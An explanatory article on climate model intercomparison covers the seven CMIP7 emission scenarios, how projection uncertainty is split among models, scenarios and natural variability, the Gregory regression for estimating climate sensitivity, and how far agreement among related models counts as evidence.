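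A climate model needs an emissions amount for each box of its grid, so researchers spread regional totals, such as sulphur from South Asia, over a map. This step is called gridding. For the historical emissions database CEDS, researchers divide each country's total according to maps of where emissions have occurred and add a seasonal cycle, as IAMC's *CEDS Community Earth Atmospheric Data System* explains. Land use goes through a similar but separate process. For modelling groups that need concentrations, researchers calculate them from the emissions using a simple climate model, which represents the planet with a handful of equations.

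Each modelling group receives a package of input files. PCMDI's *input4MIPs delivery summary ScenarioMIP* lists eleven kinds for the scenario runs, including emissions, land use, ozone, nitrogen deposition and population density. The list also covers the sun and volcanoes, which societies don't control. Nobody can predict eruptions, so in the files volcanic aerosol rises over nine years to its average for 1850 to 2021 and stays there. The real century will have quiet decades and a few large eruptions, and the years after a large one may well be cooler than in the scenario runs.

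### The seven CMIP7 scenarios

In the table below, "net zero" means that people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit. The 1.5°C and 2°C limits come from the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The warming figures come from Hausfather, who ran each marker through 841 versions of a simple climate model called FaIR. The table gives the middle result for warming by 2100 relative to 1850 to 1900, with the range that contains 90% of the results in brackets.

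| Scenario | Society | Path of emissions | Question | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | SSP3 | As high as plausible, after governments abandon climate policies | What happens if climate policy largely fails, and could people still adapt? | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | SSP5 | Close to High until mid-century, then down to net zero by 2100 | What are the consequences of acting very late? | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
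| Medium | SSP2 | Policies of 2025 continue | What risks do present policies imply? | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | SSP2 | Like Medium until 2040, then down to net zero by 2100 | What are the impacts if action is delayed and misses the Paris goals? | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | SSP2 | Net zero around 2070 | What would it take to stay below 2°C, and what impacts would remain? | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
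| Low-to-Negative | SSP2 | Cuts start later than in Very Low, followed by very large removals | Can the climate recover after passing 1.5°C by a wide margin? | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | SSP1 | The fastest plausible cuts | How little can warming exceed 1.5°C, and how soon can it fall again? | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

These are first estimates, and results from the Earth system models will replace them. Other estimates differ a little. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*, for example, puts High at around 3.5°C. In the same simple model, the CMIP6 scenarios ranged from 1.5°C to 4.7°C, so the range has narrowed mainly at the top. The designers now consider the highest CMIP6 emissions implausible, which has long been disputed, and they decline to give any scenario a probability.

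Scenarios with similar temperatures in 2100 can still differ greatly. High-to-Low and Medium are a tenth of a degree apart that year, but Medium is still warming and passes 3°C around 2110, whereas emissions in High-to-Low have already fallen to about zero. Low-to-Negative and Very Low also end up at similar temperatures, but by 2150 people have removed 2,360 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in Low-to-Negative, roughly sixty years of today's emissions, compared with 655 billion tonnes in Very Low.

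The three lowest scenarios may be too close together to distinguish in climate model results. Researchers designing the CMIP6 set proposed gaps of 0.25 to 0.3°C between scenarios, but the gaps between these three are about 0.1°C in 2100. Natural variability can easily hide a difference of that size in a single run. Van Vuuren and colleagues ask each modelling group for at least five runs of every scenario if possible, and suggest giving priority to the low scenarios. They do not settle how large a gap is needed.

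A marker can also differ from its written description. The description of Medium-to-Low specifies net zero by about 2100, but in Hausfather's figures for the marker, the world by then removes 9 billion tonnes a year more than it emits.

All seven scenarios continue to at least 2150, and extensions run to 2500 for researchers who study ice sheets and sea level. The designers draw the emissions curves for these later centuries using simple rules rather than integrated assessment models, because nobody can say anything useful about the economy of 2300.

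### Why the scenarios start from emissions

In CMIP6, every group gave its climate model the same carbon dioxide concentrations for a given scenario. Calculating those concentrations from emissions required an estimate of how much carbon dioxide the land and ocean would absorb. Because all the groups used the same estimate, their results did not reflect the uncertainty in it.

In the Medium marker, carbon dioxide emissions total about 2,814 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2100. Every 7.8 billion tonnes that stay in the air raise the concentration by one part per million. By a rough calculation, the concentration rises by 180 parts per million if half of the emissions stay in the air and by 198 if 55% do. The same emissions will cause more warming in the second case.

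CMIP7 therefore prefers emissions-driven runs for the scenarios, as it does for the historical experiment. These runs are also better suited to scenarios that rely on planting forests, as several do. An Earth system model can simulate how well those forests grow in a hotter climate, but in a run with fixed concentrations, a dying forest would not change the carbon dioxide in the air.

The change applies only to carbon dioxide. Groups still receive concentrations for methane, nitrous oxide and the other long-lived greenhouse gases. In its April 2024 draft, ScenarioMIP said that few groups had experience running everything from emissions, and that requiring it would have reduced the number taking part.

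Some climate models have no carbon cycle, so they cannot calculate even the carbon dioxide concentration from emissions. Groups using these models receive a middle estimate of the concentration, so their results will probably cover a narrower range. The width of the CMIP7 ensemble will then depend partly on how many groups used each method. To measure the effect, groups that run their models from emissions also run the Medium scenario with the supplied concentrations, and the High and Low scenarios too if they have time.

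Van Vuuren and colleagues named the new scenarios after their emissions, because the emissions are what the runs have in common. An older label like SSP2-4.5 includes a level of forcing. Once each Earth system model calculates its own carbon dioxide concentration, the forcing differs between models, and a single number in the name would be wrong for most of them. Temperature would be an even worse choice, because it is the result the groups are trying to find.

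### Many societies, one emissions path

Each marker comes with a particular society, but the designers call these societies illustrative. For High, the teams tried both SSP3, a divided world with little interest in the climate, and SSP5, a rich world that relies on fossil fuels. The two produced similar emissions, with SSP5 often slightly higher. The designers chose SSP3 because its people would find it harder to adapt, which makes the scenario more useful for studying impacts. They used SSP5 for High-to-Low because a rich society with advanced technology could more plausibly cut its emissions after 2050.

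An impact researcher can therefore combine the climate from High with a different society. This saves a great deal of computing, but it is safe only if the climate depends on total emissions and hardly at all on who emits them. That is a good assumption for carbon dioxide, which mixes through the whole atmosphere. Aerosols and changes in land use act more locally. Studies with single climate models have found that their location affects regional climate, while comparisons of many models have not found a consistent pattern. Van Vuuren and colleagues take this as support for the assumption, though they want more research. The support is fairly weak, because the models may disagree about the pattern of a regional effect and still all be right that the effect exists.

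For the same reason, the designers set aside questions of fairness. Critics of earlier scenarios have complained that large gaps in income and energy use between countries persist throughout the century. Van Vuuren and colleagues agree that the subject is important and encourage other researchers to write fairer scenarios, but they reply that a fairer world with the same total emissions would produce much the same results in a climate model. The criticism still has some force, because people also read these scenarios as descriptions of how the world might develop, and the published markers will be much better known than any later variant.

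### Why climate damage is left out

None of the seven scenarios includes harm from climate change. In the High scenario, the world warms by more than 3°C, but heat does not reduce harvests and floods do not slow the economy.

The scenarios leave out climate damage mainly so that impact researchers don't count it twice. An integrated assessment model might already have reduced wheat yields by 10% because of heat. A crop researcher who combined its farming figures with the projected climate would then calculate a further 10% loss and report a total of 19%, when the right answer was 10%. Integrated assessment models also cover only some kinds of damage, and in too little detail, so including it would have made the scenarios look more complete than they were.

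Van Vuuren and colleagues judge the scenarios plausible on the assumption that climate impacts do not occur. This assumption matters most for High, the scenario at the top of the range, where the impacts would be worst. Severe damage might shrink the economy and its emissions, or it might make countries less able to replace their coal plants.

The written stories can also include causes that the models leave out. In Medium-to-Low, politicians act later in the century partly because they can see the damage from climate change, but the integrated assessment model behind the scenario doesn't include that damage. The designers encourage teams to produce versions that do, which would at least show whether emissions change much.

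### Public review and its limits

Planning began at a meeting in Reading, England, in June 2023. Participants agreed on six scenarios, and High-to-Low later became the seventh. The organizers presented their first ideas in two webinars that September and then sent a draft to an advisory group of about 80 people around the world. In spring 2024 they invited comments from any scientist or other user. The paper was submitted to a journal in December 2024, went through another public review with two formal referees, and appeared in April 2026.

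Between the April 2024 draft and the final paper, the requested number of runs per scenario rose from about three to at least five, and the end date of the scenario extensions moved from 2300 to 2500. Several scenarios that the draft described as "overshoot" scenarios, after their temperature, later received names based on emissions.

The last round of review probably had less influence than the earlier ones, because seven integrated assessment teams were already building the scenarios when the journal's referees read the paper. The teams started work in September 2024, three months before the paper reached the journal, and had nearly finished when it was accepted in January 2026.

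Outsiders also had to wait for the marker data, which were open only to registered researchers from February to August 2026 and became public on 1 September. Until then, the registered researchers could not post the figures on social media or submit papers based on them. *ScenarioMIP-CMIP7 IAM quantification* (2026) explains that the teams needed time to write the papers that other people would cite. IIASA, the Austrian institute that hosts the scenarios, says these papers are intended for a special issue of *Environmental Research Letters*.

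## How identical runs reveal where climate models disagree

Once modelling groups have run the same scenarios, the archive contains dozens of different temperature curves for this century. Researchers first work out how much of the spread comes from the scenarios, how much from differences between climate models and how much from chance. They then use the artificial experiments in the DECK to find out why the models differ.

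### Splitting the variance

A widely used method comes from Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*. They wanted to know how much of the uncertainty better climate science could remove. They took 15 climate models from CMIP3, all of which had run the same three emission scenarios, and divided the variance of the 45 resulting curves into three parts:

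Total variance = M + I + S

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. M is the part of the variance that comes from differences between climate models, I is the part from natural variability (also called internal variability), and S is the part from the choice of scenario.

To estimate these terms, Hawkins and Sutton fitted a smooth curve, a fourth-order polynomial, to each temperature series from 1950 to 2099. They treated the curve as the model's response to the forcings and the wiggles around it as natural variability. I is the variance of the wiggles, averaged over the 15 models, and they assumed it stays the same all century. M is the variance among the smooth curves under one scenario, averaged over the three scenarios. S is the variance among the three scenario averages, each taken across the models. They gave more weight to models that had warmed by about the right amount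 by 2000, though this made little difference.

In an invented example, two climate models each run the same two scenarios. Warming by 2060 is 1.5°C under low emissions and 2.1°C under high emissions in the first model, and 2.5°C and 3.1°C in the second. The variance of two numbers is the square of half the distance between them. The models are 1°C apart under either scenario, so M is 0.25. The scenario averages are 2.0°C and 2.6°C, so S is 0.09. If natural variability has a standard deviation of 0.1°C, I is 0.01. The total is 0.35, of which the climate models account for 71%, the scenarios for 26% and chance for 3%. Squaring the distances makes the largest source look more dominant than it is. Here the models account for nearly three times as much variance as the scenarios, although they are less than twice as far apart.

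In Hawkins and Sutton's results, the choice of scenario hardly mattered for about the first 30 years, even in individual regions. Over the first decade, natural variability made up 40 to 60% of the uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, differences between climate models were the largest source of uncertainty almost everywhere. They accounted for more than 70% of it at high latitudes, probably because models disagree about the feedbacks that speed up warming there. By the ninth decade, the scenario dominated over much of the globe, though still not at high latitudes. Hawkins and Sutton concluded that, for anyone planning a sea wall for the next few decades, most of the uncertainty comes from sources that research could at least partly reduce.

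### A test with large ensembles

Hawkins and Sutton used only one run of each model under each scenario, so they relied on the smooth polynomial curve to separate the model's response from chance. This can go wrong because natural variability includes swings that last for decades. The curve follows such a swing, and the method then counts it as part of the model's response, so chance variation looks like disagreement between models.

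In *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) measured this error. They used seven large ensembles, each with 16 to 100 runs of a single climate model. For each ensemble, they treated every run as if it came from a different model and applied the polynomial method. M should have been zero, because all the runs came from the same model.

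For global temperature, the false disagreement peaked at about 10% of the total variance around 2020 and fell below 5% by 2040. For global rainfall, it reached about 25% in the 2020s. For temperature over the British Isles, it peaked at between 10% and 50%, depending on the ensemble. The older method is therefore sound for global temperature but risky for a single region, although using many models partly cancels the error. Where large ensembles exist, researchers can avoid the polynomial by averaging each model's runs to get its response and using the spread among those runs as natural variability.

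Lehner and colleagues also applied the original method to CMIP5 and CMIP6. The table gives the shares of variance in local temperature, averaged over the globe. The figures for natural variability are the remainder after subtracting the other two shares.

| Phase and decade | Climate models | Natural variability | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP5, 2015–2024 | 14% | 55% | 31% |
| CMIP5, 2045–2054 | 26% | 9% | 65% |
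| CMIP5, 2085–2094 | 24% | 2% | 74% |
| CMIP6, 2015–2024 | 40% | 58% | 2% |
| CMIP6, 2045–2054 | 65% | 9% | 26% |
| CMIP6, 2085–2094 | 45% | 1% | 54% |

Climate models account for much more of the variance in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, partly because the models diverged more and partly because the scenarios started later. Historical forcings ended in 2005 in CMIP5 and in 2014 in CMIP6, so by 2015 the CMIP5 scenarios had already been diverging for a decade. The shares therefore depend on the design of the experiments as well as on the climate. The CMIP7 scenarios cover a narrower range than those of CMIP6, which will tend to make S smaller even though emissions are no easier to predict.

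Even with large ensembles, M still includes the effect of adjustable settings, because CMIP does not collect versions of each model with different settings.

In CMIP6, differences between climate models accounted for over 60% of the variance in projected global rainfall at the end of the century, compared with about 45% in CMIP5. When Lehner and colleagues compared the models at the same level of global warming instead of in the same year, the difference between the two phases disappeared. The CMIP6 models differed more in how much warming they projected, but not in how rainfall responded to that warming.

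### The abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide

To study how models disagree about warming itself, researchers use the DECK run that abruptly quadruples carbon dioxide. At first the planet takes in much more energy than it gives off. As it warms, it loses more heat to space and the imbalance shrinks. The planet reaches its eventual warming when the imbalance is zero, but a model with a full ocean takes thousands of simulated years to get there.

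Gregory, Ingram and colleagues (2004), in *A new method for diagnosing radiative forcing and climate sensitivity*, found a way to avoid the wait. For each year of the run, they plotted the imbalance N on the vertical axis against the warming T on the horizontal axis. The points fell close to a straight line:

N = F − λT

F is the forcing, and T is measured relative to the control run. λ has the opposite sign here from the one it had in the earlier formula for climate sensitivity, so it is the extra energy the planet loses for each degree of warming.

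Before any warming, T is zero and N equals F, so the line meets the vertical axis at the forcing. Its downward slope is λ, which combines all the feedbacks. The planet is back in balance when N is zero, and the warming is then F/λ. Researchers halve this to get the sensitivity to a doubling:

ECS = F / (2λ)

Two climate models could both have a forcing of 7.0 watts per square metre but different values of λ, 1.0 in model A and 0.7 in model B.

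| Warming so far | Imbalance in model A | Imbalance in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2°C | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 4°C | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 7°C | 0 | 2.1 |
| 10°C | – | 0 |

Model A reaches balance after 7°C of warming and model B after 10°C, so their sensitivities are 3.5°C and 5.0°C. Since both start from the same forcing, the whole difference comes from the feedbacks. If the two lines had started at different heights and run parallel, the difference would have come from the forcing.

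Model A closely resembles a real case. Gregory and colleagues tested the method on a British model whose simplified ocean is only 50 metres deep, so it settles in about 20 years. The fit gave a forcing of 7.0 and a λ of 0.99, which imply an eventual warming of 7.1°C, and the model settled at 7.2°C.

### Where the approximation fails

With a full ocean, the points do not stay on a straight line. Gregory and colleagues used HadCM3, a version of the British model with a complete ocean. In the first 90 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, λ was 1.19, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 3.1°C. In another run, which reached quadrupled carbon dioxide gradually and continued for over a thousand years, λ was only 0.27 from year 500 onwards. Extending that flatter line to zero gave a sensitivity of about 5°C, which they considered a lower limit.

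The slope flattens partly because some parts of the ocean warm much later than others, and the feedbacks depend on where the warming is. A line fitted to the early years therefore usually underestimates sensitivity, and many researchers call the result "effective" climate sensitivity to distinguish it from the true equilibrium value. Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020), in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, found that leaving out the first 20 years of the usual 150 raised the estimate by 6% on average in CMIP6, and by 11% in CMIP5.

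This is why Dunne and colleagues recommend 300 years for CMIP7. The extra 150 years add points from the later, flatter part of the line. In HadCM3 the slope after year 500 was much flatter than in the first century, so even 300 years may miss some of the warming. A run of a thousand years or more would be better, but few groups could run one.

Halving the result introduces another approximation, because quadrupling carbon dioxide does not produce exactly twice the forcing of doubling it.

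Two researchers can get different sensitivities from the same files. Zehrung, King and colleagues (2025), in *Standardising the “Gregory method” for calculating equilibrium climate sensitivity*, identified 32 ways of preparing the data and fitting the line, and tried them on 44 CMIP6 models. The overall range hardly changed, but the estimates for some models changed considerably. For one model with an irregular grid, a common shortcut for calculating global averages lowered the estimate by 11%. The usual regression assumes that all the random variation is in N. A fit that allows for variation in both N and T lowered the estimate for the Norwegian model NorESM2-LM by 24%, or 0.65°C.

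Zehrung and colleagues propose a standard procedure for CMIP7. They found a stronger statistical case for an alternative to the usual regression, but kept the usual one because the method already tends to underestimate climate sensitivity and the alternative gives even lower values. The choice is defensible but awkward, since it uses one error to offset another.

### Tracing the CMIP6 increase to clouds

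Zelinka and colleagues applied the method to 27 CMIP6 models. The models' climate sensitivities ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7°C in CMIP5, and the average rose from 3.3 to 3.9°C. Nine models exceeded the CMIP5 maximum.

The increase in spread was statistically significant, but the increase in the average was not. Some centres submit several closely related models, so Zelinka and colleagues counted each centre once, which makes significance harder to reach. Flynn and Mauritsen, in *On the climate sensitivity and historical warming evolution*, found a similar range of 1.8 to 5.5°C in 25 models and concluded that random sampling did not explain the shift. The 44 models that Zehrung and colleagues analysed later had almost the same range, so the early results were not due to which groups had finished first.

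Because sensitivity equals F/(2λ), a higher average had to come from stronger forcing, a smaller λ, or a change in how the two combine. Zelinka and colleagues shifted the forcings of the CMIP5 models until their average matched that of CMIP6, changing nothing else, and then did the reverse with the CMIP6 models. Averaged over the two shifts, the mean sensitivity changed by 0.11°C, a fifth of the actual increase of 0.55°C. Shifting λ in the same way changed it by 0.33°C, so the feedbacks contributed three times as much as the forcing.

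The very highest sensitivities also arose because the CMIP6 models with the smallest λ had about average forcing, whereas their CMIP5 counterparts had the weakest forcing, which kept their sensitivity down. With λ at 0.7, raising the forcing from 6.0 to 7.0 raises the sensitivity from 4.3°C to 5.0°C. A follow-up study, *Correlation Between Cloud Adjustments and Cloud Feedbacks Responsible for Larger Range*, used fixed-ocean runs, which measure the forcing separately. It found that models in which clouds amplified warming more by letting in sunlight tended to have weaker forcing in CMIP5 but slightly stronger forcing in CMIP6.

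To find out which feedbacks had changed, Zelinka and colleagues used radiative kernels, which are tables of how much the planet's energy balance changes for a small change in temperature, water vapour or surface reflectivity at each location. Multiplying the kernels by the changes in a model's quadrupling run gives the size of each feedback, and correcting for these effects isolates the contribution of clouds. On average, the non-cloud feedbacks were essentially the same in CMIP5 and CMIP6, but the low-cloud feedback rose from 0.09 to 0.21 watts per square metre per degree.

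Low clouds reflect sunlight, so the planet absorbs more energy when they shrink or thin. Most of the change was outside the tropics, especially over the Southern Ocean. Clouds outside the tropics contributed about 0.4°C to the average sensitivity in CMIP6, compared with 0.1°C in CMIP5.

Zelinka and colleagues then used the control runs, where carbon dioxide stays constant, to examine how low clouds between 30 and 60 degrees south responded to ordinary variations in sea temperature and four other conditions. In the CMIP5 models, warmer water on average went with more low cloud and more water in the clouds, while in the CMIP6 models the clouds hardly responded. So the same difference between the phases appears even without added carbon dioxide, which suggests it comes from how the models represent clouds.

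A plausible explanation involves supercooled water, droplets that stay liquid below freezing. When an icy cloud warms, droplets replace some of its ice, which makes the cloud brighter and offsets some of the warming. Clouds in the CMIP6 models seem to contain more liquid and less ice to begin with, so this brightening is weaker. Researchers had found a similar change in one American model when they adjusted its supercooled water to match observations better.

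More realistic clouds do not guarantee a more realistic sensitivity. Zelinka and colleagues point out that the change may have exposed errors in other feedbacks. Some of the highly sensitive models closely reproduce the warming since 1850, while others do not. Assessors later treated the most sensitive models with caution. The explanation also describes the average across many models and may not apply to each one.

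### Carbon dioxide in emissions-driven runs

Researchers can use emissions-driven runs to test a climate model's carbon cycle by comparing the carbon dioxide left in the simulated air with measurements.

Gier and colleagues (2020) did this with satellite data in *Spatially resolved evaluation of Earth system models with satellite column-averaged CO2*. Errors in the CMIP5 models ranged from 20 parts per million too low to 25 too high, and the CMIP6 range, given earlier, was somewhat narrower. The average error fell much more, from 10 parts per million too high to 2. But this average makes the models look more accurate than they are, because large errors in opposite directions cancel out.

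Carbon dioxide rises by about 2 parts per million a year, so a model whose concentration is 20 parts per million too high is about a decade ahead of the real atmosphere. By a rough calculation, the excess adds a quarter of a watt per square metre to the forcing.

The carbon budget helps to narrow down the cause of such an error:

Emissions = increase in the air + uptake by the ocean + uptake by the land

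Every group prescribes the same fossil fuel emissions, so if too much carbon dioxide stays in the air, the land and ocean together have absorbed too little. Researchers can then check each separately. *Causes and implications of persistent atmospheric carbon dioxide biases* examined 15 Earth system models from CMIP5 and found that weak ocean uptake contributed to the excess in many of them. Many groups have since added nitrogen to their land models, because plants need it to grow and its supply can limit how much extra carbon they take up. *Representation of the Terrestrial Carbon Cycle in CMIP6* (Gier et al., 2024) compared concentration-driven and emissions-driven historical runs from CMIP5 and CMIP6 to assess the effect of such changes.

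Running the same model both ways also helps locate faults in how it simulates land. If its plants grow too slowly even with the observed carbon dioxide concentration, the fault is in its simulation of plants or climate. If the problem appears only in the emissions-driven run, the simulated concentration is the more likely cause. In *Fresh Eyes on CMIP Model Biases*, a July 2026 review, Brown, Bischof and colleagues expect such errors to matter more in CMIP7, because more of its scenario runs start from emissions.

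### From a common run to a targeted experiment

Research on clouds and on carbon followed the same steps. Modeling groups ran an experiment with the same input. Researchers then calculated a diagnostic, a quantity that depends mainly on one part of the model, such as the slope λ or the ocean's uptake of carbon. They then studied the part where the models differed most more closely, often through a special project with its own experiments.

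The line fitted to the quadrupling run gives both the forcing, F, and λ, so an error in one affects the other. The Radiative Forcing Model Intercomparison Project designed the fixed-ocean runs to measure F separately. C4MIP, the carbon-cycle project, has separated two effects of carbon dioxide in a similar way. In one version of the 1% experiment, plants and the ocean respond to the rising concentration while the radiation code still receives the pre-industrial amount. In another, only the radiation code receives the rising concentration.

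These follow-up experiments are necessary because differences between models can cancel out. A climate model with a forcing of 8.0 and a λ of 1.14 has a sensitivity of 3.5°C, the same as model A in the earlier example. Anyone who compared only the final warming would conclude that the two models agreed, although they differ in both forcing and feedbacks. The method also works only if every group saves the same intermediate quantities, such as the energy flows at the top of the atmosphere, which were needed to draw the line.

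CMIP7 is automating the routine part of this work with its Rapid Evaluation Framework, software that runs a standard set of diagnostics on newly submitted results. To choose the diagnostics, the organizers surveyed the community and received 47 replies. Brown and colleagues report that, among diagnostics for the Earth system as a whole, climate sensitivity received the second most first-place votes, after historical changes in climate. Some respondents worried that diagnostics combining several variables, as climate sensitivity does, would be prone to error. The procedure Zehrung and colleagues recommend for calculating it needs five variables from each model and the exact year in which the quadrupling run branched off from the control. They found that modeling groups had sometimes recorded that year wrongly.

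## What agreement among climate models does and does not show

The experiments described so far expose differences between climate models, but many people who use CMIP results care more about where the models agree, for example that a region gets drier in nearly every run. How much confidence that agreement justifies depends on how the models entered the ensemble and what they have in common.

### An ensemble of volunteers

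CMIP takes whatever the modelling groups submit, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for it as a pollster can for a random sample of voters. Researchers call the result an "ensemble of opportunity". Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, in *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, describe contributors that range from large, long-established centres to newer groups running adapted versions of existing models. Some centres also submit several versions of one model, such as one with a fine grid and one with a coarse grid, so a plain average counts their choices about clouds more than once.

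No one can draw a random sample of all the climate models that would fit known physics and past observations, because no list of them exists. The spread of CMIP results may therefore be narrower or wider than the real uncertainty. It will be too narrow if the models share an error or all leave out the same process, and too wide if it includes models that better use of observations would have ruled out.

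### Family trees

Climate models resemble each other partly because many share components or were developed from the same earlier models. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models using only the similarity of their simulated temperature or rainfall in control runs. Models from the same institution fell close together, as did successive versions of one model and models that shared an atmosphere component. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) found that CMIP5 models agreed better with observations than those in earlier phases, but that most were still closely tied to their predecessors. The new ensemble was therefore not an independent check on the old one.

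Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, searched papers, documentation and modelling centres' websites to trace the origins of the atmosphere code in 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP. The published version, *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (2023), sorts the models into 12 main families, whose members often have similar climate properties. A modelling centre may copy an existing model, change parts of it and rename it, which hides the relationship from anyone who only downloads the results. Code that is open or widely licensed probably spreads furthest, whether or not it is the best.

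Modeling groups also share individual components. American, Canadian, British and Norwegian models use a scheme called McICA to calculate how radiation passes through a cloudy sky, so a flaw in McICA would affect all of them.

But models can also be similar for good reasons. A group may have copied a piece of code because it was good, and two independent models may give similar results because both are close to the truth. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from a shared mistake using the models' output alone.

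### How many models are there really?

Suppose ten climate models each have an error with two parts. One part, typically 0.7°C, comes from an approximation that all ten use. The other, also typically 0.7°C, is independent between models. Together they give each model a typical error of about 1°C. When researchers average the ten models, the independent errors partly cancel, leaving 0.7/√10, or about 0.2°C. The shared error stays at 0.7°C, so the average is still wrong by about 0.7°C. The average of just two models with fully independent errors of 1°C would be slightly more accurate.

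Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated the effective number of models in CMIP3. One of their two methods is equivalent to

N_eff = N² / (sum of all r²)

where N is the number of models and r is the correlation between the errors of two models. The sum runs over every pairing in both orders, including each model with itself. In the example, the correlation between any two models is 0.5. The sum is then 10 × 1 + 90 × 0.25 = 32.5, and N_eff is 100/32.5, or about 3. This is a little higher than the answer from averaging because it measures how many distinct patterns of error there are, rather than how accurate the average is.

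Pennell and Reichler compared a real ensemble of 24 models with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall and cloud cover, for 1979 to 1999. Even after they removed the error pattern common to the whole ensemble, the 24 models were equivalent to only about 7.5 or 9 independent ones, depending on the method. With the common pattern left in, the formula above gave three or four. They estimated that a twenty-fifth model would have added 1 to 1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models had been independent.

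These figures are rough. The count ranged from about 3 to 15 for individual quantities. It is also based on errors in simulating today's average climate, and models may share errors about future warming to a different degree. Still, a margin of error calculated as if the 24 models were independent will be much too small.

### When agreement counts as evidence

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker asked what follows when nearly all climate models agree on a prediction, such as more than 2°C of warming between the 1890s and the 2090s. She considered several arguments for treating such agreement as evidence for the prediction, and found that scientists could not show that the conditions for any of them were met.

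One argument for trusting an answer that all the models share is that at least one model in the ensemble is probably good enough to get it right. This argument requires the ensemble to cover the range of plausible models thoroughly. Gluck (2023) explains in *Robustness of Climate Models* that an ensemble of opportunity is more likely to be clustered in one part of that range, and that nobody knows where the range ends.

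Another argument treats the models as a jury. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters decide independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than any single voter. With eleven independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If all eleven copy the same voter, the figure stays at 60%. If they decide independently but are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding more such voters lowers that figure further. The argument therefore requires models that are independent and right more than half the time, and climate scientists often have trouble establishing either condition for a given question about the future.

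Parker nonetheless wrote that expectations of a warmer world are well founded, because they rest on much more than agreement among models. Another philosopher, Elisabeth Lloyd, puts more weight on what the models have in common. As Gluck describes her view, the models share an account of how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and evidence from outside the models supports both that account and the results it produces. On this view, confidence comes from the tested physics rather than from agreement alone.

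Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, thinks Parker's standard is too strict for yes-or-no questions. Agreement on those questions would fail as evidence only if the models were extremely similar or if some model did worse than a coin toss, and intensive testing would probably have exposed a model that bad. But he finds agreement of little use for choosing between overlapping answers. If every model puts climate sensitivity between 2.5 and 4°C, they all agree that it lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and also that it lies between 2 and 5°C. Their agreement gives no reason to prefer one of these ranges, and most current research is about choosing a range.

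Dethier's defence is persuasive for questions with a wide margin, such as whether the world will warm, but weaker when the answer lies near a threshold. In her later book, *Climate Science* (2024), Parker gives the example of whether a change will exceed natural variability. If the true change is close to that threshold, a small bias shared by many models can lead most of them to the wrong answer. She also observes that strong agreement tends to occur on questions that scientists could already answer with confidence.

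In the maps for its sixth assessment, the IPCC marked a local change as a robust signal if at least 80% of models agreed on its direction and at least 66% showed it exceeding natural variability. The IPCC did not claim that passing this test made a result likely to be right.

### A failure that the models share

Most models agree with each other but not with observations on some sea surface temperature trends. Since about 1980, the eastern tropical Pacific and much of the Southern Ocean have warmed little or cooled slightly. Most CMIP6 models simulate warming in both regions over the same period, and the observed trends lie at or beyond the edge of the CMIP6 range.

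Part of the mismatch may be chance, since the world's one actual history may have included an unusual natural swing. But the less often any model reproduces the trends, even over many runs, the more likely it is that the models share an error. They may respond wrongly to greenhouse gases, produce natural swings that are too small, or lack an input such as extra meltwater from Antarctica. The ensemble average cannot be used to tell which of these errors is present, because each would affect most of the models together.

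The mismatch matters beyond the two regions because cool water in the eastern Pacific favours low cloud, which reflects sunlight. The observed pattern has therefore probably held back global warming somewhat, and warming could speed up if the pattern fades. Anyone who uses the warming of recent decades to judge climate models has to make an assumption about whether the pattern will last.

### Scoring, weighting and constraining

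Until recently, the IPCC normally gave every model equal weight, a practice known as "model democracy". One justification is that the average of many models often matches past climate better than any single model does. Parker adds a political reason for equal weighting, which is that it spares the IPCC from declaring that some country's leading model is poor. But equal weighting ignores known differences in quality and counts near-copies several times. Researchers have developed three main alternatives.

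Researchers can score each model against observations and drop the worst or give them less weight. The ranking depends on which variables they compare, because a model that simulates rainfall well may simulate sea ice badly. *Systematic benchmarking of climate models* (Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes benchmarking as a way to help users choose a model for a purpose, rather than a search for the best one. A good score can also come from errors that cancel. In some CMIP6 models, errors in the amount of cloud offset errors in the water the clouds contain, so the clouds' simulated effect on radiation looks more accurate than it should. Modelling groups may also have tuned their models to the same observations that researchers later use to score them.

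Past performance is also an imperfect guide to the future. Katzenberger and colleagues cite research that found only a weak correlation between how well models reproduced the past and how much change they projected. One cautious response is to remove only severely unrealistic models. The essay *How to judge a model beauty contest?* suggests requiring models to pass minimum standards on several measures, which would give developers less reason to tune for a single score.

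A second approach combines performance with independence. Knutti and colleagues proposed such a method in 2017. In outline,

weight = closeness to observations / (1 + similarity to the other models)

Two identical models would have a similarity of 1, so each would get half the weight and together they would count as one. Choosing the measures is difficult. Kuma and colleagues note that weighting by performance can discard a model that is unusual but plausible, which makes the spread too narrow. Weighting by independence can penalize groups for adopting good code, and rewarding diversity can give outliers too much influence. Even so, when Kuma and colleagues weighted CMIP5 and CMIP6 by family or code, part of the difference in average climate sensitivity between the two phases disappeared, which means some of the apparent change had come from which families were well represented.

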